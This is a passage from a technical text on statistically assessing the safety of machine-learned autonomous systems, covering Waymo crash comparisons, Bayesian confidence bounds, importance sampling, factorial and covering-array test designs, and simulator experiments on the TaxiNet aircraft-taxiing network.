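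The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made a separate comparison using a different method. Its researchers read the crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents that were not crashes. They judged that a reasonable person would have called the police for only 22 per cent of the remaining 736 crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's rate of such crashes 68 per cent below that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, and its rate of injury crashes 81 per cent below. The result varied by city, from 76 per cent lower in Phoenix to 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. The abstract of the underlying study, *Rise of the machines*, adds that the automated vehicles were unlikely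 to be the striking vehicle or the main contributor to a crash.

So the record is now long enough to settle a question that Kalra and Paddock thought would be very hard to settle, at least for the streets where these cars drive, but it is too short to settle it for deaths. At the 2013 human rate, we would expect about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, and a much safer fleet might have one or none. With numbers this small, a good result could be luck, and Waymo itself says that it has too few miles to compare fatal crashes statistically. Showing that a fleet meets the European Union's indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 miles per hour.

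### Freeways and closed lanes

The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo had too few miles. Waymo began taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025, but on 11 November 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from them. According to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, and in a separate incident a Waymo car had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It had done the same after similar incidents in May, then made corrections and gradually resumed the service from late July.

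None of this contradicts the crash figures. The company says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries. If so, they do not appear in the crash statistics. An agency that counts injuries is measuring a different kind of failure from one that counts cars driving into closed lanes, so anyone who claims a failure rate has to state which kind they mean.

Only the miles that contain a rare condition provide evidence about how a car handles it. Suppose a car meets some awkward situation once in 100,000 miles. A record of 271 million miles then contains about 2,700 such encounters. Even if all of them went well, the upper bound on the failure probability per encounter would be about one in 900.

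### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The first assumption is that the tests are a random sample from the operational profile. Suppose the taxiing aircraft fails in one run in 10,000 by day and one in 100 at dusk. If 2 per cent of the test runs are at dusk, the overall failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At an airport where 20 per cent of runs are at dusk, it is about 21 in 10,000, seven times higher. Tests sampled from the first profile could therefore support a claim that the aircraft fails in at most one run in 1,000, but that claim would be false at the second airport.

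The test oracle also has to catch the failures. If it misses half of them, n runs with no observed failures support a bound of 6/n instead of 3/n. For a component that decides when to brake, the right answer may be unclear. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that if a car brakes and nothing bad happens, the log does not show whether braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and the result depends on a model. They also found that when logs record failures without distinguishing missed dangers from needless alarms, even an assessor who tries to use them cautiously can make dangerously optimistic claims.

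Independence fails most obviously for camera pictures. A network that processes 30 pictures a second produces 3,000 results in 100 seconds, but if results tend to be good or bad in blocks of 100, those 3,000 passes count as only about 30 independent trials, and the bound on the failure rate is one in ten. Treating a whole taxi run as one test removes much of this problem, though not all of it, because ten runs on the same foggy morning are not independent either. The same problem applies to fleets. The three Waymo cars that entered one closure on one day were running one company's software in one situation, so counting them as three independent failures would be a mistake.

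Salako and Muhammad call independence approximate at best for components of this kind. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines what an assessor can still claim when independence is in doubt. One of its results for driverless cars is that, surprisingly, seeing some failures can allow confidence in a bound to grow towards certainty. This is probably because a perfect record is consistent with both a good system and a bad one whose failures come in clumps that haven't started yet, while a few isolated failures are evidence against clumping.

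### Why retraining weakens earlier evidence

The bound also assumes that the system in service is the one that was tested. When engineers edit one function of a conventional program, they can often trace which other parts depend on it and argue that the rest behaves as before. Retraining a network like TaxiNet may change any of its two million parameters, and each parameter can affect the output for many pictures, so nobody can trace the effects in the same way. Strictly, failure-free runs from before the retraining don't count towards the bound for the retrained network.

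Engineers should replay the old runs on the new network in a simulator. But if pictures from the earlier failures went into the new training data, passing those runs again is weak evidence of a low failure rate, because they are no longer a random sample of what the network will encounter.

Waymo's record combines miles from many software releases. The company says it pools them because research on earlier safety systems did the same and because dividing the miles would leave each part too small for statistical analysis. It adds that most of the miles are recent because the service has grown fast. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whom Sataua interviewed, objects that the software and vehicles keep changing, so the technology may differ today from when many of the miles were recorded.

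Reimer has a point. If twenty releases had shared the 271 million miles equally, each would have driven under 14 million. Human drivers would have about three serious-injury crashes over that distance, and a release with no such crashes would narrowly miss the 95 per cent standard. The pooled record is strong evidence that Waymo's programme has reduced crashes so far, but much weaker evidence about its next release. Waymo says that it clears each new release by other methods before deployment, which amounts to conceding that it can't rely on mileage to do so.

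### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference takes into account what the assessor knew before testing, which the rule of three leaves out. It starts with a distribution of belief over possible failure rates (the prior) and revises it as results come in. But hardly anyone can justify a whole distribution, and when tests produce few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior's shape.

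Conservative Bayesian inference requires an assessor to state only the prior beliefs he or she can defend, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal. Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim after the tests, and reports that confidence.

Call the goal ε, the prior confidence in it θ, and the claimed bound p, where p is higher than ε. For tests without failures, Zhao and colleagues proved that the worst prior has only two points. It places all of θ exactly at ε, and all of the remaining doubt just above p, where the system breaks the claim but is as hard as possible to expose by testing. After n passes, confidence in the claim is at least

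θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Suppose the designers of the taxiing aircraft aimed for one failure in 100,000 runs, and the claim is one in 1,000. With 90 per cent prior confidence that they met their goal, 755 passes are enough for 95 per cent confidence in the claim, a quarter of the 2,995 that the rule of three requires. With 50 per cent prior confidence, it takes about 2,970 passes, almost as many as the rule of three requires. With 10 per cent, it takes about 5,190.

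Zhao and colleagues did the same calculation for Kalra and Paddock's fatality rate, with a goal of one hundredth of the human rate. The failure-free miles required fell from 275 million to 69 million with 90 per cent prior confidence that the goal was met, but rose to 476 million with 10 per cent confidence. No amount of failure-free driving supports a claim of a rate lower than the goal, because the assessor stated no belief about rates below it.

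Under this method, a single failure greatly increases the testing required. To support a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, a fleet that has had one death needs 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for a Bayesian calculation that starts with all failure rates equally likely. The difference arises because the worst prior changes when a death occurs. It now assigns the 90 per cent probability to a car so nearly perfect that a death is almost impossible, so the single death is strong evidence against that belief.

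The method therefore depends on a justification for the 90 per cent. For conventional software, this can come from the design process and the record of similar systems built in the same way, but a network has no comparable basis. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the figure on simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, such as one that stops the vehicle, together with simulation and any verification of the network. For the taxiing aircraft, an assessor without such evidence can't justify entering 0.9 in the formula. If the assessor can justify only 0.1, the method requires more testing than the rule of three.

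The same approach can estimate how many miles a software update must drive without a death. Suppose version A has driven 69 million such miles, enough for the claim above that it is at least as safe as a human driver, and version B replaces it. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure, B needs about 19 million of its own. At 80 per cent, it needs about 170 million, more than A needed from scratch. This is because A was backed by 90 per cent confidence in a demanding goal, whereas B is backed only by an 80 per cent belief that it is no worse than A. Zhao and colleagues apply the same calculation to moving an unchanged car to a new city.

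### Bootstrapping from early operation

Even with a good prior, nobody can test for the whole lifetime of a fleet before the first aircraft enters service. With bootstrapping, the developer first tests only enough to justify confidence in a short initial period with few systems in use. Experience from that period then supports confidence in a longer one with more systems.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if a system has run for n hours without failure and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failure is only about even. They add that if the assessor was already 95 per cent confident that the system has no faults, n hours without failure make another 10n likely. Supporting a first year of 100,000 hours of operation would then take 10,000 hours of failure-free testing, which is feasible. If that year also passes without failure, it supports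 about a million more hours, and so on.

Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent confident that the taxiing aircraft's failure rate is zero, and assigns the other 5 per cent to whatever failure rate makes the prediction worst. If the system then completes 10,000 hours of tests without failure, the probability of no failure in the next 100,000 hours is at least 96.4 per cent. Without any tests, it would have been at least 95 per cent. Nearly all of the confidence therefore comes from the prior, and the tests add only 1.4 percentage points.

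Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of self-driving cars, has criticised bootstrapping. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he rejects the method when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it when there is justified confidence beforehand. He also objects that it exposes the earliest users to more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that the estimated risk is higher at the start, but argue that this is ethically acceptable because the estimate is low enough in every period and later experience only reduces it.

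Their reply holds if the first period is safe enough, but the worked case suggests that this condition is hard to meet. A guaranteed 96.4 per cent chance of running for 100,000 hours without failure still allows a 3.6 per cent chance of failure in that time, or an average of 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That might be tolerable if the failure is rolling slowly onto grass, but it is several hundred times the ceiling for a catastrophic failure. A stronger prior would close the gap, but for a learned component the prior is the weakest part of the argument.

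Bootstrapping also depends on the assumption that the future will resemble the past. Bloomfield and Rushby note that software updates and changes in the environment, among other things, can break this assumption, and a growing service has both. Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. This staged expansion roughly follows the bootstrapping approach, but years of driving on city streets gave Waymo little evidence about closed lanes on a freeway.

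Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and fixing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps operating in the meantime, as airlines do, and some repairs are imperfect. But each repair changes the system, and for a retrained network the assessor has to argue again that the new version is no worse.

### Importance sampling in simulation

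In importance sampling, a simulator produces rare conditions more often than they occur in service. The raw results then overstate the failure rate, but the tester can correct them if they know how much each condition was over-represented. Let π(x) be the probability of condition x in real use and q(x) its probability in the simulated tests. Each failure under condition x is given the weight π(x)/q(x), and the estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs.

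Suppose low sun on a wet taxiway occurs in one taxi run in 10,000, and the aircraft fails in one in 100 of those runs. These failures contribute one in a million to the overall failure rate. Ordinary random simulation would produce one such failure per million runs on average. Instead, the tester simulates 10,000 runs and sets low sun and a wet taxiway in half of them. About 50 of those 5,000 runs fail, and each failure has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. The weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by 10,000 runs gives an estimate of one in a million, with a standard error of about 14 per cent of the estimate.

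The estimate can be badly wrong despite its small standard error, which reflects only the failures that the tester knew to look for. The other 5,000 runs covered all the remaining conditions, and none failed. By the rule of three, the failure rate in ordinary conditions could still be as high as 3/5,000, six hundred times the estimate. A single failure among those runs would have a weight of about 2 and would raise the estimate from one in a million to about 200 in a million.

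Automatic versions of the method can make this worse. The cross-entropy method runs a batch of simulations, shifts the sampling towards the conditions that led to failures or near-failures, and repeats. If the first batch finds the failures on the wet taxiway but misses those on a worn centreline under patchy snow, later batches concentrate on the wet taxiway, and the final estimate appears precise but covers only one of the two problems. A sensible precaution is to reserve a fixed share of the runs for ordinary random sampling and to report the bound from those runs separately.

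The weights also depend on the real frequencies. If low sun and a wet taxiway coincide in one run in 1,000 rather than the assumed one in 10,000, their true contribution is ten times the estimate, and running more simulations will not reveal the mistake. Salako and Muhammad note that methods of this kind typically need a fully specified prior, detailed data or a validated simulation model. For the taxiing aircraft, that means weather and lighting records from the airports it will use, and a simulator whose glare affects the network as real glare does.

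## Choosing test conditions by experimental design

Random tests that follow an airport's operating records can estimate how often the taxiing aircraft fails, but they are slow to show which conditions cause the failures, because a wet surface, worn markings and a low sun might coincide only a few times a year. In a designed experiment, the tester chooses the conditions and varies several at once, in a pattern that allows their effects to be separated.

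### Setting up the experiment

The tester first chooses the response, the quantity to measure in each run. When failures are rare, the aircraft's largest distance from the centreline is a better response than pass or fail. If the aircraft fails in one run in 1,000, an experiment of 128 runs has an 88 per cent chance of containing no failures, which would leave no variation in the pass-or-fail results to analyse. With an 8-metre limit, a run that reaches 1 metre and one that reaches 6 metres both pass, but the difference in distance suggests which conditions are more likely to lead to failure.

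The type of response measured determines the statistical model. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, match logistic regression to pass/fail results, Poisson models to counts of failures, and normal models to most continuous measurements. For times to failure, they recommend distributions such as the Weibull. They add that failure times hold more information than pass/fail results, because pass/fail results can be derived from failure times.

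The next step is to choose the factors, which are the conditions to vary, and the levels, which are the values each factor takes. Using two levels per factor keeps the experiment small.

| Letter | Factor | Low level (−) | High level (+) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sun angle | High, at noon | Low, in mid-afternoon |
| B | Cloud | Clear | Overcast |
| C | Rain | Dry surface | Wet surface |
| D | Markings | Fresh | Worn |
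| E | Speed | Slow | Fast |
| F | Camera offset | Mounted as designed | Shifted on its mount |
| G | Season | Summer | Winter |

Every combination of factor levels has to be possible. Rain seldom falls from a clear sky, so factor C describes whether the surface is wet, since a surface can stay wet after the clouds have gone.

After choosing a design, the tester puts the runs in random order. On a real taxiway the lens collects dirt during the day, and if all the wet runs came last, the effect of the dirt would look like an effect of water. The tester can't randomise the season, so they repeat a block of runs in each one. Replication, meaning several runs at the same settings, shows how much the offset varies when none of the seven factors has changed. If a simulator returns the same result for the same inputs, the repeats need different starting positions or gusts of wind.

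With each factor coded as x = −1 or x = +1, the usual model is

largest offset = β₀ + Σ βᵢxᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + noise.

The main effect of a factor is the average response at its high level minus the average at its low level, which equals 2βᵢ. The βᵢⱼ terms are two-way interactions. For example, sun height and cloud cover interact if a low sun is harmful under a clear sky but harmless under cloud. Finally, the tester uses the fitted model to predict the worst settings and runs new tests there, which also checks the model.

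### From 128 runs to eight

A full factorial design includes every combination of levels, so seven two-level factors need 2⁷ = 128 runs. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann report that one simulated taxi down the runway takes about three minutes because their simulator runs in real time. The full factorial would therefore take about 6.4 hours. It estimates 127 effects separately, but 99 of these are interactions between three or more factors. If those interactions are small, most of the runs provide information that the tester doesn't need.

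Leaving runs out causes aliasing, in which two effects share one estimate. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, gives the example of a four-run chemical experiment in which the catalyst goes up whenever the temperature goes down, so no analysis can determine which of them changed the yield. A fractional factorial design deliberately aliases the important effects with effects that are probably negligible.

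For 16 runs, the tester uses all 16 combinations of A, B, C and D and sets the other three factors by multiplying signs: E = ABC, F = BCD and G = ACD. For instance, speed (E) is high in the runs where the signs of A, B and C multiply to plus. The estimates of the main effects are then free of two-way interactions, but the 21 two-way interactions share seven estimates.

| Aliases | In words |
|---|---|
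| AB = CE = FG | sun × cloud, rain × speed, camera × season |
| AC = BE = DG | sun × rain, cloud × speed, markings × season |
| AD = CG = EF | sun × markings, rain × season, speed × camera |
| AE = BC = DF | sun × speed, cloud × rain, markings × camera |
| AF = BG = DE | sun × camera, cloud × season, markings × speed |
| AG = BF = CD | sun × season, cloud × camera, rain × markings |
| BD = CF = EG | cloud × markings, rain × camera, speed × season |

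To test seven two-level factors in eight runs, the tester takes all combinations of A, B and C and sets the other four factors as D = AB, E = AC, F = BC and G = ABC. *Fractional Factorial Designs*, in MathWorks' documentation for its statistical software, warns that such a design keeps the number of runs low by confounding main effects with two-way interactions.

| Main effect | Two-way interactions that share its estimate |
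|---|---|
| A, sun | BD, CE, FG |
| B, cloud | AD, CF, EG |
| C, rain | AE, BF, DG |
| D, markings | AB, CG, EF |
| E, speed | AC, BG, DF |
| F, camera | AG, BC, DE |
| G, season | AF, BE, CD |

Suppose the aircraft strays 5 metres when the sun is low and the sky is clear, because its shadow causes errors in the network's output, and 1 metre in all other conditions. Two of the eight runs combine a low sun with a clear sky. The analysis gives estimated effects of +2 metres for sun, −2 for cloud and −2 for markings, although the markings make no difference. A tester who accepted these estimates would conclude that repainting the centreline makes the aircraft stray 2 metres further.

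With the 16-run design, the estimated effect of the markings is zero, as it should be. The −2 now appears in the first row of the alias table, so it could be the interaction between sun and cloud, rain and speed, or camera and season. Sun and cloud are the likely pair because they have large main effects and the other four factors have none. Four more runs that vary only sun and cloud would show whether the interaction is between them. A tester who has already run the eight-run design can also separate the main effects from the two-way interactions by running it again with every sign reversed.

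Engineers often change one factor at a time from a baseline instead. For seven factors this also takes eight runs, but each effect is estimated by comparing just two runs, so its standard error is twice that of the eight-run fractional design. If the baseline is an overcast noon, no run combines a low sun with a clear sky, and the tester never sees the failure.

### Six runs that contain every pair

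A covering array of strength t includes every combination of levels of any t factors in at least one run, but it is not designed to estimate effects. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) tabulates the smallest possible sizes. For seven two-level factors, covering all pairs takes 6 runs, all triples 12, all combinations of four factors 24, of five 42 and of six 64.

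To build the six-run array, the tester sets every factor low in the first run. For each factor, the tester then picks a different set of three of the other five runs, and sets the factor high in those three and low in the other two. Any two of these sets share at least one run, where both factors are high. Each set also contains a run that the other lacks, which gives the two mixed combinations, and the first run has both factors low. There are ten ways to choose three runs from five, so six runs are enough for up to ten factors. Seven runs are enough for 15.

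| Run | Sun | Cloud | Surface | Markings | Speed | Camera | Season |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Clear | Dry | Fresh | Slow | As designed | Summer |
| 2 | Low | Overcast | Wet | Worn | Slow | As designed | Summer |
| 3 | Low | Overcast | Dry | Fresh | Fast | Shifted | Summer |
| 4 | High | Clear | Wet | Worn | Fast | As designed | Winter |
| 5 | Low | Clear | Wet | Fresh | Slow | Shifted | Winter |
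| 6 | High | Overcast | Dry | Worn | Fast | Shifted | Winter |

If the shadow again causes a failure when the sun is low and the sky is clear, run 5 fails and the other five pass. Of the 21 pairs of settings in run 5, thirteen also occur in runs that passed, which leaves eight possible causes. These include the true cause, but also a wet surface with fresh markings, a slow speed with a shifted camera, and winter with a low sun. The failure might also need three settings at once. Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) point out in *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* that a covering array detects failures caused by interactions up to its strength, but does not guarantee that the tester can identify the cause. To find it, the tester needs further runs that change the settings of run 5 a few at a time.

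| Design | Runs | Simulator time | Combinations included | What the tester can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full factorial | 128 | 6.4 hours | All | Every effect |
| Fractional factorial | 16 | 48 minutes | Every triple | Main effects, and two-way interactions in groups of three |
| Fractional factorial | 8 | 24 minutes | Every pair | Main effects, if two-way interactions are negligible |
| Covering array | 6 | 18 minutes | Every pair | No effect separately |

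For this aircraft the covering array is a poor choice, because two more runs would include every pair twice and also give rough estimates. Covering arrays become attractive when there are dozens of factors or many levels, as in software with a long list of settings. The smallest possible array size is then usually unknown, though NIST, the US standards institute, says it is known for pairwise arrays of two-level factors. NIST also offers a library of ready-made arrays. Grömping counts 21,964 of them and warns that some are substantially larger than the smallest known.

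### Factors that vary continuously

Testing a factor at only two levels can't reveal a response that rises and falls between them. The sun moves through a continuous range of angles, and a network might do well at 9 a.m. and 2 p.m. but badly at noon. Adding levels quickly increases the number of runs. Testing every combination of six factors at four levels each takes 4,096 runs and still covers only four values of each factor.

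A space-filling design spreads the runs through the whole range instead. In a Latin hypercube, the commonest kind, the tester divides the range of every factor into as many slices as there are runs and uses each slice once. Sixty runs then include 60 different sun angles, 60 different speeds and so on. Lian, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Do-AIQ*, needed a more elaborate version to evaluate an algorithm that finds wrongly labelled training data. Ten of their factors were the shares of ten classes in the data, which must add up to one. For these they chose the design points that minimise

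Σ 1 ÷ [(x₁ − y₁)² (x₂ − y₂)² … (x₁₀ − y₁₀)²],

where the sum runs over all pairs of points x and y. If two points have nearly the same value of any factor, their term becomes enormous, so minimising the sum keeps the points apart in every factor as well as overall.

After the runs, the tester fits a response surface, a formula that predicts the response at untested settings. A quadratic surface adds squared terms to the earlier model so it can curve. For seven factors it has 36 coefficients, and it can describe only one peak or trough along each factor. Lian and colleagues judged that a quadratic model would have too many parameters for their problem and a linear one would be too simple, so they used a Gaussian process.

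A Gaussian process predicts the response at a new setting from the results at nearby settings, and gives a margin of uncertainty that grows with distance. Suppose the largest offset averages 2 metres over all conditions, with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, and a run at 2 p.m. reached 5 metres. If the model assumes a correlation of 0.8 between results half an hour apart, its prediction for 2.30 p.m. is 2 + 0.8 × (5 − 2) = 4.4 metres, with a standard deviation of 1.5 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.9 metres. For a time so distant that the correlation is zero, the prediction returns to 2 metres, give or take 1.5. With many runs the calculation uses matrices:

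prediction = μ + kᵀK⁻¹(y − μ), variance = τ² − kᵀK⁻¹k.

Here y lists the results so far, μ is the overall mean, and τ² is the overall variance. K holds the covariances between the completed runs, and k holds the covariances between each completed run and the new setting.

A tester can use the uncertainty to choose the next run. To map where the aircraft exceeds 8 metres, the tester should run the next test where the prediction is close to 8 metres and the uncertainty is large, since a test at a setting that is clearly safe or clearly unsafe adds little information.

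Like a grid of tests, the method can miss an abrupt change between nearby settings. Suppose a network fails only within one 150-metre stretch of a 2,000-metre runway. Ten evenly spaced starting points are 200 metres apart and can all miss that stretch. A smooth surface fitted to the ten good results then predicts good results between them, with a small margin of uncertainty. With random starting points, the tester needs 39 runs for a 95 per cent chance of hitting the stretch. If the failure occupies a tenth of the range of each of three factors, the tester needs about 3,000 runs for the same chance.

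### What experiments on taxiing networks found

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* describes how researchers from Boeing and two universities tested TaxiNet in X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator. They varied the aircraft's sideways position, its distance along the runway, its heading, the cloud type, the amount of rain and the time of day. They drew more than 4,000 random combinations and simulated 30 seconds of taxiing for each. To pass, the aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay there. It passed in 55.2 per cent of runs and left the runway in 9.1 per cent.

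Plots of the results against one or two factors at a time showed three problems. The aircraft tracked badly in the dim light of early morning. It veered off the runway when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along, where another runway crosses and hides the markings. The third problem was an interaction between cloud and time of day. At 8 a.m. the aircraft did much worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 p.m. it did much worse under a clear sky. Averaging the results over the day would hide much of this interaction.

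The researchers suspected that the afternoon fluctuations came from the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the picture shortly after noon and is much fainter under cloud. They ran a small controlled experiment with a clear sky, a fixed starting position and evenly spread times of day, once with the simulator's shadows on and once with them off. Without shadows, the fluctuations disappeared. The researchers also repeated the failed runs using the true position instead of the network's estimates. All of these runs passed, which showed that the fault was in the network and not the controller. The two follow-ups took a few lines of code, and they support a causal claim that the 4,000 random runs could not support alone.

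In *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, He, Yu and colleagues, a NASA-led team, analysed a similar wing-camera system in the same simulator. They fitted regression trees, which divide the range of conditions into regions and use a simple model in each, and chose new runs near the predicted boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. When they varied the camera's brightness and contrast over runs of 1,500 pictures, the boundary was curved, so separate limits for brightness and contrast would not describe it accurately. They also placed a black square ten pixels wide on the picture to imitate dirt on the lens. In most positions it made little difference, but performance fell drastically when it was near the horizon or the front wheel. One failure was unrelated to vision and occurred because the aircraft had run out of fuel at the start of the runway.

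He and colleagues also found that success fell sharply after 1 p.m., once the wing's shadow reached the runway. He and Schumann put the drop after 2 p.m. and attribute it to the network's training, which used only pictures taken at 9 a.m. They also compared two networks. The first performed better overall, but the second was less sensitive to dirt, so the better choice depends on the condition of the lens. It is reassuring that two teams found the same weakness, but both relied on the way X-Plane draws shadows.

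### Searching for failures in driving simulation

A tester can also combine a covering array with an automatic search. In *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues simulated a car approaching a pedestrian who steps out in front of a parked vehicle. The factors included the speeds of the car and pedestrian, the car's position in its lane, the model and colour of the parked vehicle, and the colours of the pedestrian's clothes. Their array covered every three-way combination of values among the four factors they thought most critical and every two-way combination among the rest, which took 195 tests. The car violated the requirement not to hit anything in 67 of them.

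The search that followed used a measure of how close each passing test came to failing. For a requirement to stay within 1.5 metres of a line, for example, the margin is 1.5 metres minus the largest offset, and a negative margin is a failure. Tuncali and colleagues started from the passing tests with the smallest margins and used simulated annealing, a method that makes small random changes, keeps those that reduce the margin, and occasionally keeps one that increases it to avoid getting stuck. Limited to 300 more simulations, the search found 5 more collisions. For a requirement that the car detect visible obstacles promptly, the array found 65 violations and the search found 8 more.

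The search found far less than the array, but it began where the array had found nothing, so failures were harder to find. The scenario was also severe. At the top speed of 30 metres per second, the car was 42 metres away when the pedestrian was directly in front of it. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 56 metres to stop from that speed. Some of the 67 collisions may therefore be due more to the limits of braking than to any fault in the network.

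### An experiment without repeats

Factorial designs also suit systems that involve no images or vehicles. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied two AI coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, which had to build statistical models of how people play a word game. The researchers crossed the two agents with two tasks, two measures of quality, three levels of reasoning effort, three ways of splitting the data and two amounts of training data, and ran each of the 144 combinations once. Four runs produced invalid simulations, which left 140.

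Between the lowest and highest effort settings, the median number of newly processed tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) rose from 29,400 to 91,600 for Claude Code and from 69,600 to 170,500 for Codex. Quality on the assigned measure rose slightly on average in all four combinations of task and measure, but none of the increases was statistically significant after correction. A combined score of quality minus cost fell as effort rose in all eight subgroups, and the fall was significant in seven. This last result depends heavily on the score's equal weighting of quality and cost, since cost was almost certain to rise with effort.

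The lack of repeats, which the researchers acknowledge, matters more. An agent can produce a different model each time from the same instructions. Within each subgroup of up to 18 runs, the analysis estimated six coefficients and treated all remaining variation as noise. That variation combines the agent's randomness with any interaction the analysis left out, such as extra effort helping only when data are scarce. Running every combination twice would have separated the two. The median cost was $0.60 per run for one agent and $4.19 for the other, so a second set would probably have cost hundreds of dollars in fees, though the longest run took over 70 minutes.

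### How many conditions combine in a failure

The case for small covering arrays rests on a finding about conventional software. Tuncali and colleagues cite studies in which tests of two-way to four-way combinations found more than 90 per cent of failures. Lawrence and colleagues also cite evidence that most errors come from interactions among a small number of inputs. A plausible reason is that a program takes a wrong branch when a few conditions hold together, and programmers rarely write a decision that depends on ten variables at once.

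A neural network has no such branches, and every output depends on all the pixels, so the finding does not automatically apply to learned components. The evidence from these components is thin and mixed. TaxiNet's known failures involved one or two factors, but the researchers looked for them in plots of one or two factors at a time and could easily have missed a failure that needed four. Tuncali and colleagues show a detector that found both a blue car and a pedestrian in blue trousers. When both colours changed to white, it missed the car, and with a different model of white car it found the car but missed the pedestrian. Detection here seems to depend on the combination of the vehicle's shape and the colours.

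The number of factors that combine to cause a failure also depends on how the tester defines them. TaxiNet's shadow problem is an interaction between time of day and cloud, but a tester who had listed "shadow in the picture" as a factor would have traced it to that factor alone. Because the tester has to devise the list of inputs for a camera, whereas a conventional program's interface fixes it, a rule about how many inputs combine has no fixed meaning.

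A developer with a simulator can test the rule instead of relying on it. Running the full 128-run factorial ten times takes 64 hours at three minutes a run. For each combination that fails, the developer can look for the smallest group of settings that always produces the failure, then check whether pairs or triples account for nearly all the failures. The result holds only for that network and those factors, and retraining may change it.

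No design helps with a factor that is missing from the list. The seven factors above don't include position along the runway, so if every run started at the near end and lasted 30 seconds at taxiing speed, none of the 128 would reach a crossing 1,450 metres away. Letting unlisted conditions vary at random gives some protection, because large differences between runs with the same listed settings are a sign that an unlisted factor matters.

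### Error rates by scenario

In a designed experiment, the tester chooses how often each condition occurs, so the results for each scenario are more useful than the overall average. TaxiNet's 55.2 per cent pass rate applies to hours spread evenly from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. and starting positions up to 8 metres off the line, a mix that no airport would produce. The pass rate at a given airport is the average of the scenario rates, weighted by that airport's operational profile.

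Breaking results down also leaves few runs in each scenario. Spreading 4,000 runs over half-hour periods gives about 167 per period, and dividing these among six cloud types leaves about 28 per scenario. Even if all 28 pass, the upper limit on the failure rate in that scenario is about 10 per cent. If the tester also checks each of the 144 scenarios for an unusually high failure rate at the 5 per cent significance level, about seven will look bad by chance. Testers should therefore name the important scenarios beforehand, or confirm a suspicious one with new runs.

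TaxiNet's retraining shows that an overall pass rate can hide poor performance on parts of the runway. Training a new network on an equally large but more varied set of pictures raised the pass rate to 82 per cent. A training set that concentrated on the crossing and the start of the runway raised it to 86 per cent, but this network did worse along the rest of the runway than the more broadly trained ones. When the researchers trained the 82 per cent network further on pictures of the crossing alone, its pass rate fell to 73 per cent. Training it instead on the same number of general pictures raised the rate to 85 per cent.

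### Checking the simulator

All the results for taxiing and driving came from simulators, which can mislead testers. The TaxiNet researchers noticed that X-Plane seemed to draw no rain until the rain setting reached about 25 per cent, so a tester who set it to 10 per cent would have recorded successful runs in light rain when the simulated weather was dry. Training and testing a network in the same simulator, as developers did for the taxiing system that NASA analysed, is a deeper problem. The network may do well because it has learned how that simulator draws a runway.

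Engineers can check the simulator directly by comparing pairs of pictures. They tow or drive the real aircraft along a taxiway, record its surveyed position with each photograph, and recreate the same position, time and weather in the simulator. They give both pictures to the network and subtract one estimate from the other. If the difference averages 0.1 metres at noon but 1.2 metres under a low sun, the simulator is usable only for the noon tests. How realistic the pictures look to a person matters less, because a network may react to small differences in texture that people don't notice and ignore an obviously fake tree.

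Even if single simulated pictures match real ones, the whole loop may behave differently. To check this, engineers can run the same eight-run or 16-run design on a real taxiway and in the simulator, and compare the estimated effects. If the largest offset has a standard deviation of about 0.5 metres between identical real runs, eight runs estimate each effect with a standard error of 0.35 metres. That is precise enough to detect an effect of a metre or more that the simulator has missed. Engineers should also check the aircraft's simulated movement by comparing turning circles and stopping distances with measured ones. Otherwise an error in the steering could cancel an error in the pictures and make the simulator look accurate.

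Engineers can recreate the conditions that caused simulated failures on a real taxiway, at low speed and with a pilot ready to brake, to see whether the system fails there too. They should also try to reproduce every real failure in the simulator. This second check matters more, because a simulator that misses real failures gives false assurance, while one that produces spurious failures wastes engineers' time. It is also harder to carry out, because a good system has few real failures to reproduce.

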